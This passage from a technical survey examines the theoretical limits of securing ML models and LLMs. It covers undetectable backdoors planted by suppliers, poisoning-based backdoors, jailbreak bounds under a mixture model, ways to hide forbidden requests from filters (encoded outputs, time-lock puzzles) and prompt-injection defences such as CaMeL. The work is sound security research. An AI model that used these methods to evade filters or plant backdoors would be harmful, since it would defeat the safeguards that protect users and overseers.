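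The method works because the correct labelling is one of the candidates. If h mislabelled many of the accepted inputs, the correct labelling would disagree with h on those inputs while agreeing with it on the training data, so the search would not have stopped. The system also rejects few ordinary inputs, since every alternative it uses agrees with h on nearly all the training data.

With n training examples and a batch of n inputs, the error rate on the batch and the rejection rate on ordinary inputs are both at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the available classifiers are. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is about 1%, which allows about a thousand errors in the batch, so an attacker who needs only one error could still succeed.

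The guarantee also assumes that the correct labelling belongs to a known class of limited flexibility, and it doesn't limit how many of the attacker's inputs the system rejects. An attacker might therefore be able to overwhelm the people who review rejected inputs. The system needs to examine inputs in a batch, as *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) also notes. An attacker who finds one input that a fixed classifier mislabels can send it repeatedly, and the system can detect the attack only from the repetition.

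### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A buyer may also want to know whether a supplier has tampered with the model itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that buys a loan classifier with a hidden backdoor. The supplier can sell applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval. The bank's accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never trigger it.

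One of their constructions works for any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. Someone who lacks the key and can only query the models cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. A second type of construction remains undetectable even if the buyer inspects all the weights and training data, but the researchers proved this only for two simple kinds of network. The supplier trains the network honestly, except that the supposedly random numbers used in training contain a secret pattern. To find the pattern, the buyer would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

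In E2025, Vassilev and colleagues call these backdoors "information-theoretically undetectable", which is wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues claim only that a "computationally-bounded observer" can't detect them. An observer with unlimited computing power could solve the underlying problem and find the pattern, so the limit is computational. It also depends on unproven assumptions. The proof for one kind of network assumes that lattice problems are hard to solve, and the proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random graph. If someone found a fast method for one of these problems, the corresponding proof would fail.

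Undetectable backdoors also make it harder to certify robustness. If a supplier can plant one in a model from a robust training method, the backdoored model has an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust model. No efficient method can then certify the robust model at a radius that includes those examples, because the certificate would distinguish the two models. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by certifying the vote over noisy copies of the input instead of the original model, but the supplier can design a backdoor that uses changes larger than the certified radius.

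Attackers who can only poison the training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a defender who wants to work out which inputs trigger a backdoor. If the attacker can teach a model the trigger rule through labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attacker and defender both succeeded with an easy rule, and neither did better than chance with a cryptographically hard one. But a defender may struggle to collect inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the result doesn't cover how to detect that a backdoor exists.

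### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that removes backdoors without detecting them, much as washing your hands removes germs whether or not you can see them. The paper illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo n (as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2) and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the defence picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right sum, without anyone having to locate the program's errors.

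The same idea works for a machine learning model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The defence combines the model's answers on random inputs that each look like ordinary data, so corrupting the answers around one chosen input doesn't help the supplier. That corruption does defeat randomized smoothing, which queries only points near the input, so the vote can be stable and wrong. The correct answers for photographs of road signs follow no known pattern of this kind, but Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

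The defence also does extra computation on each input after it arrives. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study when this helps in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* They count a defence as successful if it answers an attacker's batch mostly correctly or flags it at a different rate than an ordinary batch. They prove that every learnable classification task has a single attack that fools all defenders whose computing power is well below the square root of the attacker's, a single defence that withstands all attackers whose computing power is well below the square root of the defender's, or both. For example, an attacker that performs 10¹² operations might fool every defender that performs far fewer than a million. But the defence can be very weak. With one choice of parameters, it either keeps errors to 25% or flags attacks at a rate that differs from the ordinary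 one by only 0.005 percentage points.

In generative tasks, an input can have many valid answers. Gluch and colleagues construct one such task for which, under cryptographic assumptions, no model fixed in advance withstands attackers with a certain amount of computing power. A system can withstand these attackers if it does more computation after it receives their input.

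## Can a language model or its filters be made safe against every prompt?

The perturbation radius ε limits how far an attacker may move from an original input, but a chatbot user has no original input and can type anything that fits in the model's context window (the longest text it can take in at once). Counting changed words would also be a poor measure of distance, because adding "not" can reverse a request while a complete rewrite can keep its meaning. Forbidden outputs are also hard to define. A road sign has one correct label, but *Position* points out that a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to secure.

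The attacker may be the user, who tries to get forbidden content out of the model (a jailbreak), or a third party who uses prompt injection.

### A one-in-a-million component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of an unwanted component with a small weight α and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − α. This is like secretly picking one of two writers to produce a text, with probability α of picking the bad one. Each sentence of the prompt is evidence about which writer was picked, and the model continues the text based on that evidence.

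Suppose the prompt consists of sentences typical of the bad author, and each adds β to the log-odds of the unwanted component. The log-odds start at about ln α and reach zero (even odds) after about ln(1/α)/β sentences. For α = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.5, that is about 28 sentences. The required length grows slowly as α falls, so cutting α to 10⁻¹² only doubles it. Common precautions also lengthen the required prompt but don't rule it out. For example, if the developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the length guaranteed to suffice grows by ln(1,000)/β, or about 14 sentences.

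According to Vassilev and colleagues' summary of the result in E2025, if a model has "any probability" of an undesired behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. Wolf and colleagues' abstract makes nearly the same claim, but adds "within the limits of this framework". Their theorem assumes that the unwanted component behaves badly on average after every prompt, and that it keeps differing from the rest of the model by at least β per sentence, however long the text gets. A nonzero probability is not enough. For example, if a model produced a forbidden sentence one time in a million, at random, whatever came before, an attacker might eventually get the sentence by asking repeatedly, but no prompt would make it more likely.

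Real models may be closer to Wolf and colleagues' mixture than to this one. Wolf's team tested Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody knows how to extract a model's unwanted component, so they used a copy trained to behave badly as a stand-in. Their estimates implied that a prompt of about three sentences would change the model's behaviour, and it did change after roughly that many. They found that β was about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the original one, and conjecture that safety training might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

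A strict limit on prompt length would block the prompts that the theorem constructs, but it would not guarantee safety, because some sentences may add much more than β.

### What an output filter can't see

Developers can add filters, separate programs that inspect prompts or outputs and block some of them. A filter that blocks everything is perfectly safe, so a theorem can rule out safe filters only if it also requires them to let something useful through.

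*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with models that write computer code. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever do something harmful. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and delete the user's files if it finds one. To classify this program correctly, a filter would have to settle the conjecture.

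Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite. With unlimited time, someone could check everything such a computer might do, so in practice the limit is computational. A filter can also block every program it can't prove harmless, which would stop all harmful programs but also reject many harmless ones.

Glukhov and colleagues' argument about coded outputs holds regardless of computing power. If the model can apply any reversible code to its answer and the user knows how to reverse it, a filter that sees only the coded text can't tell which of many possible messages it contains, as with a one-time pad. They conclude that such a filter must permit every output or none. They note that the argument doesn't strictly cover a filter that also sees the prompt.

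Permitting only a few approved answers gives limited protection. Even if a model can answer only "yes" or "no", each reply can carry one bit, so 8,000 replies could in principle convey a text of 1,000 eight-bit characters. In that case, limiting the number of replies would help more than improving the filter.

A user can also combine permitted outputs into a forbidden one. A malicious program may consist of functions that each have ordinary uses, and a filter that sees one request at a time can't determine how the user will combine them. But the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Any text can be assembled from the letters of the alphabet, for example, but a model that supplies the letters provides no useful information. The argument therefore shows that filtering single outputs can't be enough, but not how much the model helps an attacker. Glukhov and colleagues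 recommend ordinary security measures such as access controls and monitoring of users.

### Filters with less time than the model

A filter usually has less computing power than the model it protects. If it had as much, it would be as expensive to run, and someone would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this gap can make it impossible for the filter to catch every harmful prompt.

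Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In one such puzzle, the solver squares a number a billion times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number N. As far as anyone knows, this takes a billion steps in sequence, so extra computers don't help. But someone who knows the prime factors of N can get the answer in a few thousand steps.

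Ball and colleagues prove that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish every prompt hiding a forbidden request from innocent ones. In their proof, the attacker locks the request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. An innocent question can be worded in many ways, so the attacker can encode the puzzle in the choice of wording without making the prompt look unusual. The proof assumes that the filter is useful, meaning that it accepts innocent prompts with high probability. It also assumes that there are many different innocent prompts, because otherwise the wording could not carry a hidden message.

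This limit is computational, and it depends on the unproven assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. Ball and colleagues prove it using a model they designed for the purpose, and they concede that its behaviour may be "contrived". Their proof shows that filters fail for some models, but a filter might still work for a particular model that doesn't solve hidden puzzles. If a dishonest supplier's model shares a secret key with malicious users, no efficient filter can detect their prompts, even one with more computing power than the model. This second result relies only on a weaker, standard cryptographic assumption.

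Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for output filters, including ones slower than the model. For this result, they construct the standard of harm along with the model and give the filter no access to that standard. Their conclusion that safety "cannot be achieved" by external filters is therefore broader than their theorems. The theorems rule out a filter that protects every possible model, but most developers only need to protect their own.

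### Does Gödel's theorem let some prompts through?

NIST AI 100-2's lead author, Vassilev, claims there is a limit that holds however much computing power the filter has. The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. It uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a prompt that a policy blocks. This means that no program of length n or less can output x. A short program can output a million repetitions of "no", but almost certainly none can output a particular sequence of a million random letters.

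For large n, there are infinitely many blocked prompts that no program shorter than n bits can output, but no sound checker can prove this about any of them. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all blocked prompts and all proofs until it found a prompt with a valid proof, then output that prompt. Apart from a fixed part, the program only has to contain the number n, which takes about 30 bits when n is a billion. The program would therefore be much shorter than n bits, which contradicts the proof that no program that short can output the prompt.

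Vassilev's proof doesn't support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy". The unprovable statement is about the length of a description, not whether the prompt breaks the policy. By definition, the policy blocks every prompt in the proof, and the search program can only go through these prompts if it can already list them.

For example, a simple filter can perfectly enforce a policy that blocks every prompt containing the letter "e", yet the proof applies to that policy too. The proof also applies to a policy that blocks all prompts, which no prompt can evade, because Vassilev's theorem has no usefulness condition to exclude it.

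Vassilev also states a version for real systems, which have finite context windows. A finite list could in principle contain every forbidden prompt for such a system. The list would be far too long to store or check, but this is a resource limit rather than an information-theoretic one.

The paper's informal argument about ambiguity is stronger. A historian, a student or a thief could ask how people break the encryption that banks use. If all three type the same words, a filter that receives only those words has to treat them alike. Vassilev's practical advice, to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the rules to cover them, is reasonable and doesn't depend on the theorem.

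### Prompts as points on a line

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider defences that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They prove that such a defence can't have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so that similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged, which is the usefulness condition.
- It makes every output safe.

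Suppose each prompt is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how dangerous the model's response would be, and anything below 0.5 counts as safe. The defence leaves every safe prompt unchanged, including those just below 0.5, such as 0.4999. If the defence is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not safe.

A computer has checked the proof in Lean, so the mathematics is correct, but the theorem may not apply to prompts. It needs a connected space, meaning one without gaps, and there is no text halfway between two prompts that differ by one word. Bhatt and colleagues reply that a continuous function can always be drawn through a finite set of measured danger scores. That is true, but the point at which the defence fails may then lie between prompts, where there is no actual text.

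A filter that refuses prompts is not continuous either. In the example, it could leave everything below 0.5 unchanged and replace everything else with 0. Bhatt and colleagues use this case to show that their theorem needs continuity, and they say the theorem does not cover blocklists or classifiers that reject prompts. Yet their introduction lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences whose structure they rule out.

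The result for discrete text is much weaker. It shows that a defence which leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe must rewrite some different prompts identically. This is not much of a flaw, since any filter that answers all forbidden requests with the same refusal does it.

Their experiment also shows the importance of continuity. They arranged prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid by style and scored 82 of its cells, 66 of which were unsafe. A simulated defence that could jump up to eight cells left no unsafe cells.

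### Limiting what untrusted text can do

E2025 suggests limiting what a successful prompt injection can do, and some designers of AI agents, which use tools such as email, take this approach. If the limits hold, they contain the damage even when an attacker finds a prompt of the kind Wolf and colleagues describe.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from untrusted text but can't use tools. Ordinary deterministic software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks this information before every tool call. If a user asks the system to send a manager a summary of recent emails, a malicious email might distort the summary, but it can't add a recipient.

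Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, give CaMeL's reported results on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent for both input and output.

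The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the truth of what it writes. It also leaves side channels. If an agent visits a website only when a private document contains a certain word, the site's owner can learn from a visit that the word is there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, whose features make it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow.

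*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a related Microsoft design called FIDES. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential, and blocks consequential actions that untrusted data could have influenced. To avoid blocking too much, it hides untrusted text from the main model and has a second model extract answers in a fixed format. FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when it had suitable policies, but attacks succeeded without policy checks, so the protection depends on someone writing the right policies.

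Safety again makes the agent less useful. If a user asks an agent to carry out today's tasks from a to-do list, its actions have to depend on the list's contents. An agent that ignores untrusted text can't do this if other people can add to the list. Both designs also treat the user's input as trusted, so they offer no protection against jailbreaks. If the user pastes in text from an attacker, the system labels that text as trusted too.

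### The price of an attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers have tested designs like CaMeL mainly on fixed sets of attacks, the same kind of testing that made the broken defences look strong. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, a system that checks each tool call against written rules. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one type of attack, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

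A single success rate also doesn't show how many attempts the attacker needed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, in a test of prompt injection against coding agents. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rate was lower, evidently because some targets were much harder than others.

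*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the number of arithmetic operations an attack needs. It compares versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. To reach a 50% success rate, an attack that used the model's internal gradients needed 20 times as much computation against the larger version, while a simpler attack using ready-made templates needed less than three times as much. Since an attacker can choose the method that needs less computation, the larger model's advantage is closer to threefold than twentyfold.

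These attacks need very little computation by the standards of cryptography. The template attacks took at most an hour on one graphics processor for 200 forbidden requests, or about 18 seconds each. The tests covered only small open models and at most ten queries per request, so larger systems may take far more computation to attack. But as with robust accuracy, such tests can only give an upper bound, in this case on the least computation an attack needs.
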